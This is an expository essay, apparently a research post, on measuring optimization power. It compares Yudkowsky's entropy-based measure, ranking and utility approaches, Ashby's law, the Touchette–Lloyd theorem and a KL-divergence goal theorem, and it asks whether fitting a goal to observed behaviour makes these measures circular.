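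These measures, like entropy reduction, don't take effort into account. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher. Another commenter, responding to Yudkowsky's original post, compares climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. If the summits are equally small targets in equally large spaces, reaching either earns the same score, although the second search seems to need a more powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky replies that the measure describes the size of the target, not the structure of the space for one way of searching it, because a problem that is hard for one kind of mind may be trivial for another.

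### Rankings against utilities

In 2012 Altair tried defining optimization as the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility, so that steady optimization would mean exponential growth. The corresponding formula for the boxes gives machine A a score of (8 − 4.5)/4.5, or 0.78. Adding 100 to every utility should make no difference, but it reduces the score to 0.03.

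By 2023 Altair had come to prefer rankings. He argues that utilities are for choosing between gambles, which measuring optimization does not require. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves in whatever direction lowers the error. In natural selection, random mutations arise and some die out. Neither process involves deciding whether a small chance of a great improvement is worth a large chance of a slight loss. Altair reserves utility functions for agents, which do face such decisions and which he regards as a special kind of optimizing system.

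He also works with deterministic systems, where a process reaches one definite outcome. His case is strong in that setting, because a ranking and a baseline are enough to calculate Yudkowsky's score for that outcome.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking is not enough once outcomes are uncertain, as they are in most real environments. A ranking can still settle some comparisons. Machine A is at least as likely as machine C to reach every level of the ranking, so A beats C whichever level we choose as the cutoff. C beats an untouched ball by the same test, and the untouched ball beats B. But whether the safe machine or the gambling machine does better depends on the cutoff, so we cannot tell which is better from the ranking alone.

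Time raises a similar problem. A process passes through many states, and we cannot average their ranks without assigning numbers to the states. We can compare processes by their best, worst or middle-ranked state, or by their state at a chosen moment, but each choice can favour a different process. Altair replies that only the later state matters. If someone values having been to a concert, for example, the memory is part of their present state, so the ranking can reflect it.

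Converting ranks into bits makes averaging possible, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that the bits are then a value function. Under Yudkowsky's measure, moving from box 2 to box 1 is worth 1 bit, while moving from box 8 to box 7 is worth 0.19. The owner never said that the first improvement was five times as important as the second. The values also depend on the baseline. If the shelf tilts so that an untouched ball ends up in box 8 half the time and is otherwise equally likely to end up in any other box, moving from box 8 to box 7 is worth 1 bit, even though the owner's preferences have not changed.

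This seems a serious objection to using Yudkowsky's average to choose between gambles, but not to using his score for a single outcome. An owner who cares about gambles has to supply utilities and can then use expected utility or Garrabrant's measure.

Ranking the outcomes of each achievement separately also doesn't determine how to score several achievements together. Shannon's information adds across independent events, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the equivalent for optimization the most interesting direction for future work, but have not worked it out. Suppose the owner has two shelves of eight boxes, and a machine leaves a ball in box 2 on each. Each result scores 2 bits on its own. If the owner ranks pairs by the worse of the two boxes, 4 of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good, and the joint score is 4 bits. If the owner instead ranks pairs by the sum of the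 box numbers, balls in boxes 1 and 3 are as good as balls in box 2 on both shelves, so 6 pairs are at least as good and the joint score is 3.4 bits.

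## Do the limits on control still hold once a goal is named?

The measures so far score what a process achieves. Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, also covers what information or abilities a process needs to achieve it. Several theorems state these requirements in bits, but the best-known ones define success as low entropy or a small number of outcomes. Machine B scores perfectly by that standard, even though it always puts the ball in the owner's least favourite box. We need to check which of these limits still hold when the outcome has to be the one somebody wants.

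### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby introduces his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a two-player game. D, the disturbance, picks a row in a table of letters. R, the regulator, sees that row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R's goal is the outcome a, which it can always get by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c every time.

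Now take any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If R stays in one column, every row brings a new outcome. To repeat an outcome R must change columns, and once R has used all the columns, the next row has to bring a new one. So in a table with r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes occur, however well R plays. In logarithms this is

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the number of outcomes, of disturbances and of moves open to R. Ashby proves this while, in his words, "ignoring for the moment any idea of a target".

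Suppose a machine can only shift the ball some number of places along the shelf, with box 8 leading back to box 1. Any given shift sends balls from different boxes to different places, so the law applies. To get the ball into box 1 every time, the machine needs eight different shifts, or 3 bits of variety, and must match the shift to the starting box. Getting the ball into box 8 every time takes the same 3 bits.

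When Ashby returns to regulation, he specifies which outcomes are acceptable. He writes η for the few states compatible with an organism's life, and a regulator succeeds if every outcome falls within this goal set. If η contains g outcomes, a successful regulator produces at most g different ones, so V_R must be at least V_D − log₂ g. An owner who would be happy with box 1 or box 2 therefore needs a machine with at least 2 bits of variety, and so does an owner who would be happy with box 7 or box 8.

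So the law still holds once someone names a goal set, but the set's size is the only property of the goal that appears in it. Whether R can reach the goal depends on the table. In another of Ashby's tables, R can hold the outcome at a or at d whatever D does, but can't always get b and can never get c, because c isn't in the table. If the goal is c, R can reduce the variety of outcomes to one and still fail every time.

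Ashby says a thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits, and that those limits must be the desired ones. He writes that before designing a regulator, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". His examples are a cat, which must keep itself dry, and a fish, which must keep itself wet. Throughout the book, he assumes that outside considerations have already settled the goal.

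*The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall without a varied regulator. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The objection is fair against the slogan that only variety can destroy variety, but weaker against the law itself, because Ashby extends the law to tables with repeated outcomes. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes drops by log k. This extra term covers passive protection such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing without responding to any of them.

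Ashby and Roger Conant later proved the good regulator theorem in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They score a regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, and the best regulators make this entropy as low as possible. The simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

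Any constant outcome has zero entropy, so a good regulator in this sense could hold the ball in any box. The regulator's model can be trivial. Suppose the shifting machine also has a lever that tips the shelf and sends the ball to box 8 wherever it starts. A regulator that pulls the lever every time achieves zero entropy, and its "model" is a rule that ignores where the ball is.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

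Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, replace the count of available moves with the information that a controller actually uses. Let X be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The mutual information between the starting state and the action, I(X;A), is zero for a blind policy, which chooses its actions without any information about the state. Their theorem is

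ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

Here ΔH is the entropy reduction that the policy achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. If a policy reduces entropy by more than ΔH_blind, its actions must carry at least ΔH − ΔH_blind of information about the state. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* gave an earlier form of the bound.

The blind term is included because some environments lower entropy without help. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the incoming sound. Headphones measure the sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it. Their output therefore has high mutual information with the noise, and they can reduce noise more than earplugs.

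The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which a sighted policy chose one particular action a. On those occasions the state follows some distribution p(x|a), and the result is the same as if a blind policy that always chooses a had started from that distribution. Entropy therefore fell by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind

where H(Y|A) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once we know the action. Knowing the action cannot raise entropy on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Subtracting from H(X), and using the fact that H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A), gives the theorem.

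*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates it with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. If they don't, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than to always enter the same string, such as 11111. This makes 00000 slightly more likely and 11111 impossible, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones. The last column of the table gives the minimum mutual information we can infer from the player's results using the theorem.

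| Digits seen | Output entropy (bits) | Information certified (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.938 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.851 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.637 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.108 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.829 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

The certified figures are low because ΔH_blind is 1 bit in this game, as *Proof Explained* shows. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal chance, a player who always entered 11111 would always get 00000, removing 1 bit of entropy. Changing the starting distribution can give a higher figure. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits always wins, entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the theorem certifies 3 of the 4 bits that the player uses.

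The inequality is false if the policy is compared with blind policies that face the same starting distribution, although that comparison would be more natural. *Proof Explained* changes the game so that a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal chance. A player who sees which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy, using 1 bit of information. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.48. With the blind player as the baseline, the inequality would require 1 to be at most −2.48 + 1, or −1.48.

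Information does not guarantee a reduction either. If a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one, the player's string has 5 bits of mutual information with the computer's string but never matches it.

Like entropy, the theorem doesn't take into account which outcome the controller steers toward. In an example from Touchette and Lloyd, a controller reads a single bit and can leave it alone or flip it. It leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1, so with a perfect sensor the bit always ends at 0. This controller is optimal by their definition, because every bit of information it gathers removes a full bit of entropy. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller flips every 0 and leaves every 1 alone, so the bit always ends at 1. By their formula this controller is also optimal, because a sensor that is always wrong provides as much information as one that is always right.

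The paper describes lowering entropy, or shielding a system from sources of it, as necessary but not sufficient for stabilizing the system. Still, the theorem can miss a skilled controller for reasons unrelated to its skill. With the lever available, a blind policy can remove all 3 bits of the ball's entropy by sending the ball to box 8. If machine A instead reads the ball's position and shifts the ball to box 1, the theorem doesn't certify that A used any information, although A used 3 bits.

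### Why cross-entropy does not work in the same formula

If we simply replace entropy with cross-entropy in the Touchette–Lloyd formula, which is the obvious repair, the information term disappears. *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility, which amounts to using cross-entropy, as further work.

Cross-entropy with a fixed target is an average over outcomes, so a sighted policy's improvement is the average of the improvements from each of its actions. Each is an improvement that some blind policy could achieve from some starting distribution. A sighted policy can therefore never beat the best blind policy with the best starting distribution, however much information it has.

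In the guessing game, suppose the player wants 00000 and dislikes all other strings equally. A blind player who always enters 11111 gets the best possible improvement if the computer always picks 11111. The player needs no information about the pick because the starting distribution already fixes it. The resulting bound is true, but it cannot show that a player has any information about the pick. A useful version has to keep the starting distribution the same for both policies, and we have just seen that such a version fails for entropy.

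### A theorem with a goal distribution

A theorem from Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship solves this problem by changing the measure of success. The goal is a distribution q over outcomes, which can vary by situation. In each situation, a policy produces a distribution p over outcomes. The policy's loss is the KL divergence D(q||p), averaged over situations in proportion to how often they occur.

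This order is the reverse of the one in cross-entropy, and the theorem depends on it. If the goal is to succeed every time, D(q||p) is the negative logarithm of the chance of success. A policy that succeeds half the time in every situation has a loss of 1 bit. D(p||q) would be infinite for any policy that ever fails, so a single bit of information could make the difference between infinite loss and none.

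The theorem compares the policy with a blurred copy that has less information. Given the information it still has, the blurred copy takes each action as often as the original does, but its actions can't depend on the information it lacks. For example, machine A uses each of its eight shifts equally often to move the ball to box 1. A blurred copy of machine A with no information picks one of the eight shifts at random, so it succeeds one time in eight and has a loss of 3 bits.

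Theorem 1 says that blurring a policy raises its loss by at most the mutual information between its actions and the information that blurring removes, plus a correction. The correction is at most a constant times the square root of the policy's own loss, where the constant depends on the problem. For a policy with no loss, the correction is zero, and the argument takes only three steps:

1. A policy with no loss produces exactly the distribution q in every situation, so the blurred copy's loss is the divergence between the outcomes of the two policies.
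2. The outcomes cannot diverge more than the actions do, because both policies act on the same environment, and passing two distributions through the same process never increases the divergence between them.
3. The average divergence between the actions of a policy and those of its blurred copy is exactly the mutual information that blurring removes.

Machine A therefore uses at least 3 bits of information. The lever makes no difference this time, because it never puts the ball in box 1.

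The fellowship work illustrates the theorem with an example in which it rains half the time. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. An agent that knows nothing about the weather can do no better than toss a coin over whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in both kinds of weather has a loss of −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits. By Theorem 1, this second agent's actions must carry information about the weather.

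Nothing follows from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem here. An agent that always stays at home always fails, so its outcome has zero entropy, and it has removed the whole 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather without looking outside. The successful agent's outcome still has 0.08 bits of entropy, so it has removed only 0.92 bits and ranks below the agent that always fails when they are compared by entropy reduction.

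The umbrella example also shows why the theorem needs a correction. Suppose the agent's only mistakes are wrong choices about the umbrella. Its actions carry 0.919 bits of information about the weather. Its blurred copy chooses by tossing a coin, so blurring raises the loss from 0.014 bits to 1, an increase of 0.986. Without the correction, the theorem would wrongly limit this increase to 0.919 bits.

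The loss is infinite for any policy that always fails in some situation, even if it often succeeds overall. Someone who always takes an umbrella is suitably equipped half the time, just like the agent that tosses a coin. But the person with the umbrella has infinite loss because they fail whenever it's dry. Expected utility would rank the two policies equal if only the overall success rate mattered. The theorem is better suited to goals that require some chance of success in every situation.

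### The best policy with less information

To use Theorem 1, we have to construct the policy's blurred copy, which requires knowing how often the policy takes each action. Theorem 1a instead compares the policy with the best policy that has only the restricted information. Since the blurred copy is one such policy, the best one does at least as well, and the bound still holds. The bound now applies to every policy that achieves a given loss, so an investigator who sees only the results can use it.

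However, the bound in Theorem 1a may be weaker than the one in Theorem 1. Suppose a program labels pictures of cats and dogs, which are equally common. It can answer "cat", answer "dog" or defer to an existing label that is right 99 per cent of the time. A blind program can always defer, with a loss of only 0.014 bits, so for a program that never makes a mistake, Theorem 1a guarantees only 0.014 bits of information. But such a program can never defer, because the existing label is sometimes wrong. Its blurred copy therefore answers "cat" or "dog" at random and has a loss of 1 bit, so Theorem 1 guarantees 1 bit of information.

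The best restricted policy may be hard to find directly, so the fellowship work gives a way to approach it step by step. One of its examples is a service with six possible faults and five possible repairs. For simplicity, suppose the faults are equally likely. Repairs 1 to 4 each fix the fault with the same number, and repair 5 fixes faults 4, 5 and 6. The goal is to restore the service every time.

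A blind policy that picks each repair with probability 1/5 has a loss of 2.16 bits. The first round of updating divides a weight of 1/6 for each fault among the repairs that fix it, in proportion to their current probabilities. Repairs 1, 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. Repairs 4 and 5 split the weight for fault 4 equally, so repair 4 gets 1/12, and repair 5 gets 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/12. These totals are the new probabilities, and they lower the loss to 1.88 bits. A second round lowers it to 1.82.

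The probability of repair 4 keeps shrinking, since repair 5 fixes every fault that repair 4 fixes, and others. In the limit, the policy picks repair 5 half the time and each of repairs 1, 2 and 3 one time in six, with a loss of 1.79 bits. Any policy that always restores the service must therefore have at least 1.79 bits of information about the fault. A policy that uses repair 5 for the last three faults needs exactly this much.

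The method works for any goal that is possible, meaning that in each situation some action has a chance of producing any outcome the goal calls for. If the method starts with equal probabilities for all actions, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, divided by the number of rounds. With five repairs to choose from, 100 rounds bring the loss within about 0.02 bits of the lowest possible.

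The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a much lower figure for the same service. A policy that always restores the service removes all log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Suppose instead that fault 1 never happened and the other five faults were equally likely. A blind policy that always tried repair 1 would then fail every time, which makes the outcome certain and so removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The theorem guarantees only the difference, 0.26 bits, because its baseline includes blind policies that always fail.

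### Goals with high entropy

Some goals require randomness, as the card dealer's did. The fellowship work gives another example from poker. A player with a fairly strong hand, such as a pair of nines, raises, an opponent responds with a much larger raise, and everyone else folds. Raising again can work as a bluff, calling is often good value, and folding limits the loss. The equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, chooses randomly among all three.

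Suppose the goal is to raise a quarter of the time with a pair of nines, call half the time and fold a quarter of the time. These choices have 1.5 bits of entropy. A player who always calls with nines has zero entropy, but is predictable enough for observant opponents to win money from. Measured against the goal, that player's loss is infinite, because the goal requires some raises and some folds.

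Here the outcome that matters is the action. The blurred copy of a perfect player raises, calls and folds as often overall as the player does, but doesn't look at the cards. The copy's loss equals the mutual information between the player's cards and actions. The theorem can therefore be used to detect that the player is using the cards, even though good play is partly random.

### Knowing the state and knowing the rules

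All these bounds concern information about the present state. A controller must also choose actions that suit the way its environment responds, and *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about this as another open problem. The fellowship work suggests testing this ability by restricting the available actions. Someone who understands a Rubik's Cube can still solve it without clockwise turns of one face, since three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn. A solver that gets stuck under this restriction understood the cube less well than its earlier success suggested. The step-by-step method also works with restricted actions, so an investigator can calculate how well the best possible solver would do under the same restriction.

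In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an optimal policy reveals about the rules of its environment. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and treat all possible rules for moving between states as equally likely in advance. A deterministic policy that is optimal for a reward that is not the same everywhere then conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about those rules. With eight states and two actions, that is 8 bits. The figure is the same for every such reward, so a policy that is optimal for reaching box 1 conveys as much information as one that is optimal for reaching box 8.

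### What the goal theorem takes as given

To use the fellowship theorem, an investigator has to supply the goal distribution. They also have to know how often each situation occurs, what each action does and which outcomes to record, but experiments can help with those.

Whether the theorem can be used to detect information in an agent's actions can depend on the choice of goal. Suppose an observer thinks the agent that makes the wrong choice about its umbrella 1 per cent of the time is trying to be badly equipped. The agent's loss is now log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while a blind agent can get zero loss by staying at home. The theorem then gives no evidence of information in the agent's actions, although they still carry 0.919 bits about the weather.

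## Does naming a target put in the goal the measure was meant to find?

The measures that distinguish machine A from machine B do so only because somebody has supplied a target distribution, a goal set, a ranking or a utility function. This is disappointing to anyone who liked the idea of optimization because it seemed to avoid goals. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls coming to think of optimization as "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible." Many definitions of intelligence involve achieving goals, but he calls a goal "a mentalistic object" and points out that electrons have none. Using his definition, we could look for squeezing in any physical system without first deciding whether it has a mind.

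The complaint that the repairs are circular comes to this:

1. A measure of optimization should let us find out, from what a process does, whether it is steering and toward what.
2. Entropy reduction depends only on what the process does, but opposite directions get the same score.
3. Each repair gets its direction from an extra input that somebody has to choose.
4. What the process does leaves that choice open, because some goal fits any behaviour well.
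5. So a good score on a repaired measure may only reflect the choice of goal, and cannot tell us what goal the process has.

The relabelling proof shows that entropy reduction does not measure direction, and we have seen where each repair gets its direction from. We still need to check how well a goal can fit arbitrary behaviour, and whether the measures are meant to find goals.

### Fitting the target to the behaviour

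A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a ball that rolls down a hill with three holes. The ball gets stuck in the large hole twice as often as in the medium one, and ten times as often as in the small one. We could turn these frequencies into something like a utility function for the ball, although the commenter admits that measuring the ball's optimization against it "gets a bit circular."

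The probabilities are 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. If we use them as the target distribution q, then D(p||q) is zero and the ball matches its target perfectly. The same is true of any process if we take its own outcome distribution as the target. For example, Machine B perfectly matches a target that puts all its probability on box 8, and a ball that nobody touches perfectly matches the uniform target.

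We might hope to do better by measuring how far a process moves the ball toward the target, starting from the baseline p₀. The fall in divergence is

D(p₀||q) − D(p||q) = H(p) − H(p₀) + Σ [p(x) − p₀(x)] log₂ q(x)

and q appears only in the last term. Suppose a machine never uses some box z. Then p(z) is zero and p₀(z) is 1/8, so box z contributes −(1/8) log₂ q(z). We can make this as large as we like by making q(z) small. The machine pays nothing for it, because it never puts the ball there.

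Machine B leaves seven boxes unused. If the target gives each of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and box 8 the rest, B lowers the divergence by 84.5 bits. If it gives each of them 2⁻²⁰⁰, B lowers the divergence by 172 bits. If the target instead favours box 1 and gives every other box 2⁻¹⁰⁰, B scores −15.5 bits. We learn nothing about B from these scores that we didn't already know from seeing the ball in box 8.

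Shrinking q(x) also raises the score without limit when the machine still uses box x but does so less often than the baseline, because p(x) − p₀(x) is then negative. In this case, the final divergence grows too. The only process whose score we cannot inflate this way is one that leaves the baseline distribution unchanged, which scores zero for every target that gives each box a nonzero probability.

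Goal sets leave less room. The score of a goal set G is log₂ [p(G)/p₀(G)], and the ratio inside the logarithm is a weighted average of the ratios p(x)/p₀(x) for the boxes in G. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best score anyone can get by choosing G afterwards is

max log₂ [p(x)/p₀(x)], taken over all boxes x

If a machine spreads the ball evenly over k of the eight boxes, this is log₂ [(1/k)/(1/8)] = 3 − log₂ k, which equals its entropy reduction. A and B get 3 bits each. C gets 2, as does a machine that splits its results between boxes 7 and 8. So if we adopt goal sets to tell A from B but then fit a set to each machine, we are measuring entropy reduction again, which cannot tell them apart.

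When the machine's outcomes are not equally likely, the fitted score is higher than the entropy reduction. With a uniform baseline, entropy reduction is the average of log₂ [p(x)/p₀(x)] over the machine's outcomes, while the fitted score is the largest value of that expression.

We can also fit a ranking to the outcome after seeing it. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair ranks whatever state x a system ended in at the top. Yudkowsky's score then becomes −log₂ p₀(x), the surprisal of that exact state. In a continuous system, where any exact state has zero probability, the score is infinite.

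The best score we can get in hindsight depends on whether we fit one ranking to a long run of trials or a new ranking to each trial. The table gives these scores in bits for the eight boxes. The copying machine is the one that reproduced the owner's target distribution, with probabilities of 0.45 for each of boxes 1 and 2 and 1/60 for each of the others.

| Process | Entropy reduction | One goal set | One ranking | New ranking each trial | Fall in KL divergence |
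|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no limit |
| Machine B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no limit |
| Machine C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | no limit |
| Copying machine | 1.37 | 1.85 | 2.31 | 3 | no limit |
| No machine | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 3 | 0 |

A and B tie in every column. If we choose a new ranking after each trial, all five processes tie, including the ball that nobody touches. This problem is worse for measures that accept more detailed goals, because the extra detail gives us more to adjust.

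People can change the supposed goal to fit the behavior without using any formulas. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* returns to the switch that decides whether the world survives. One observer sees somebody save the world and give off a photon of waste heat, and the commenter asks whether another might see a photon maximizer that hit the switch by accident. A comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a player whose side would do better if someone called Shin played instead. Refusing to step aside is a failure if the goal is for the side to win, but it may be a success if the goal is to win by oneself or have fun.

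Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists this problem among its difficult cases. It doesn't treat the problem as a serious challenge, but says a good definition has to resolve it. Based on the derivations above, the problem seems more serious when someone wants to infer a goal from a score, because that person then largely controls the score.

### Removing the agent from the baseline

If we fit one goal set to many trials, the untouched ball scores zero even though we chose the set after seeing the results. The score can therefore still show that something has changed the distribution, provided we know what it would otherwise have been. But our choice of baseline may also build in what the measure was meant to find.

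Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, argues in *Meaning and agency* (2023) that naming a target does put in the goal the measure was meant to find. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, we rank outcomes by how soon the car reaches the airport and use a driver who turns at random at every junction as the baseline.

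Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways out of each, and only one of the 59,049 routes reaches the airport on time. Measured against random turning, arriving on time scores 15.8 bits. But the visitor trusts the friend, and might put the chance of arriving on time, by whatever route, at 95 per cent. Measured against those beliefs, the same drive scores 0.07 bits.

The visitor gets the larger number only by forgetting that the friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city, the car and the traffic. Demski accepts that we can often see how to do this, but suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector", because we have to identify the agent before we can forget it. He therefore sees Yudkowsky's measure as a check to run after we have found an agent, rather than a way to find one.

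The boxes were an easy case because we already knew which object was the machine. Suppose the visitor to the owner's house finds the ball in box 8 every morning, and the shelf slopes toward box 8. If the slope is part of the furniture, the ball would have ended up there anyway, and machine B scores 0 bits. If B tilts the shelf each night, removing B also removes the slope, and B scores 3 bits. To choose between these baselines, the visitor has to decide whether the slope belongs to B.

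Altair replies in the comments that the operation feels less strange to him than to Demski. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses is surprised at once, and the measure describes that surprise well. To judge a friend's competence, Altair imagines a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agrees that people can do this, but doubts that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't rely on an agent detector somewhere.

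Altair also suggests a baseline that doesn't require us to decide what counts as the machine. We consider every possible trajectory of the whole system, average how far each one climbs the ranking, and compare the actual trajectory with that average. For the boxes, we could give equal weight to every rule that assigns a final box to each starting box. There are 8⁸ such rules, and averaged over them, the ball is equally likely to end up in any of the eight boxes. Machine A then scores 3 bits against the owner's ranking.

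The drawback is that a sloping shelf with no machine near it now scores 3 bits toward its lowest box. Altair would accept this, since he treats optimization as something a whole system does. But the method is less useful to the visitor, who wants to know about B, not B and the shelf together. Altair also concedes that the method still requires a measure over trajectories, and he thinks optimization is only meaningful relative to some expectation.

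Demski's own proposal starts from the observer's honest beliefs and doesn't require her to imagine the world without the agent. Alice *endorses* Bob as optimizing for a goal U if, after learning what he chose, she would make the same choice herself in pursuit of U. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she would copy his bet.

This removes the artificial baseline, but U is still an input. A visitor would copy machine B if they wanted the ball in box 8, but not if they wanted it in box 1. Observers who know more than the agent also pose a difficulty. One commenter points out that Alice won't endorse Bob's chess moves if she plays better than he does, even though Bob is plainly trying to win. Demski would judge weaker agents from the viewpoint of a reasoner with less time, memory or data, but someone then has to choose how much less, which is again a baseline problem.

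Endorsement gives a yes or no, not a number of bits. To recover degrees, Demski ranks one agent above another if Alice would still follow the first after hearing what both chose. A commenter found that this may not produce a consistent order. Suppose Alice has to guess a hidden coin. Yves sees the coin and reports it wrongly a quarter of the time, Zoe reports it wrongly one time in a hundred, and Xena says only whether Zoe has made a mistake. (The names are added here; the commenter uses letters.) Alice follows Zoe over Yves. She also follows Yves over Xena, because Xena's report alone tells her nothing about the coin. But when Xena reports a mistake, Alice bets against Zoe, so she doesn't always follow Zoe over Xena.

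### Targets that stop being narrow

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* requires only that a system move predictably toward a small set of target configurations. This seems to avoid baselines, but "small" requires a way of measuring size, and the obvious choice for uncertain outcomes is probability. When machine A is running, the ball is certain to reach box 1, so the target has probability 1 and is as large as it could be. A better optimizer makes its target more probable, and therefore larger by this measure, when the probabilities take the optimizer into account.

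We can instead measure the target by how probable it would be with no optimizer present. This works well enough for someone who is unsure whether there is one. Suppose the visitor gives a 10 per cent chance that machine A is running and otherwise expects an untouched ball. The ball's overall probability of landing in box 1 is then 0.1 + 0.9/8 = 0.2125, which would give a score of 2.2 bits. Given that no machine is running, the probability is 1/8 and the score is the familiar 3 bits. But to make the second calculation, the visitor has to sort the possibilities into those with an optimizer and those without, so the measure can't be used to define an optimizer.

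Counting states can give badly wrong results, even though it seems more neutral. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* jokingly proposes a ranking in which the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, followed by a huge number of ways of breaking them. If there are 1,023 such ways and we count all outcomes equally, the world scores 10 bits when the laws of physics continue to hold. The commenter concludes that we need a counterfactual distribution, and that people who try to avoid one will end up using one anyway while pretending it is objective.

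*Draft: Introduction to optimization* describes several probability distributions we could choose for the rocket that brings samples back to Earth. We could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in a volume of space that contains both planets. We could instead assume that the fuel releases a certain amount of energy and spread the probability over all outcomes that release it. We could even assume that the samples follow some orbit with that energy from the launch site. Altair notes that the more we assume we know about the system, the less surprising a safe return becomes.

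Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, takes this to its extreme. If improbability is what counts, an agent's results should become less optimized as someone learns how the agent works. A programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew what result it would reach would not have written an optimization algorithm, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

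Part of this objection misreads the score, which uses the probability of the outcome assuming no optimizer is present. Knowing more about the optimizer doesn't change that probability. More knowledge can even raise the score. If the builder of the room-tidying robot learns that rooms become tidy on their own half as often as the baseline estimate, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12.

A similar dispute arose in 2008 in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One commenter suggested that checkers no longer required optimization, since a program could play it provably correctly, as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another replied that the program was the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, and that determinism was irrelevant.

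A stronger form of the objection is that somebody who knew everything would know that the robot tidies the room, and might see no sense in asking what would have happened otherwise. The experiment with two identical messy rooms is enough to answer this for robots, because people can take a robot out of a room. It is less clear what the equivalent experiment would be for natural selection on Earth.

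Altair's main reply is that Baker has mistaken a measure for a definition. Every object has a length, and there is no length without an object, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. Similarly, Altair defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and uses probability only to measure how much optimization occurred.

This answers Baker's complaint, because whether the ball has moved from box 5 to box 2 doesn't depend on what anyone expected. It doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because the definition still includes an ordering. The move from 5 to 2 is a climb under the owner's ranking, but it would be a descent if the ranking were reversed. A critic in the same discussion also finds the comparison with length too generous, since a length seems to belong to the object while a baseline belongs partly to the observer. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley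 than in a desert, but to capture that difference, the measure needs a distribution that already reflects how hard each is. The critic calls finding the right default distribution "the entire problem".

### A goal stated in advance

This shouldn't much trouble the owner of the boxes, who had a ranking before anyone switched on the machines. How well the machines do by that ranking is still a fact about the machines, just as York's distance from London is a fact about York even though somebody chose to measure from London.

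A goal fixed in advance can also fail, while a goal fitted to the outcome can't. Under Yudkowsky's measure, for any ranking chosen beforehand, the chance that the baseline alone scores b bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵇ. This is because every outcome that scores at least b bits is at least as good as the worst such outcome, and the baseline probability of doing at least as well as that one is, by definition, no more than 2⁻ᵇ. An untouched ball therefore scores 3 bits only one time in eight, but it scores 3 bits every time if we choose the ranking after seeing where it is.

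The owner can also set a baseline, because it is easy to draw Demski's circle around a machine they have bought and can unplug. They may still have to choose between reasonable baselines, and should state which one the score uses, but they don't need to detect an agent first.

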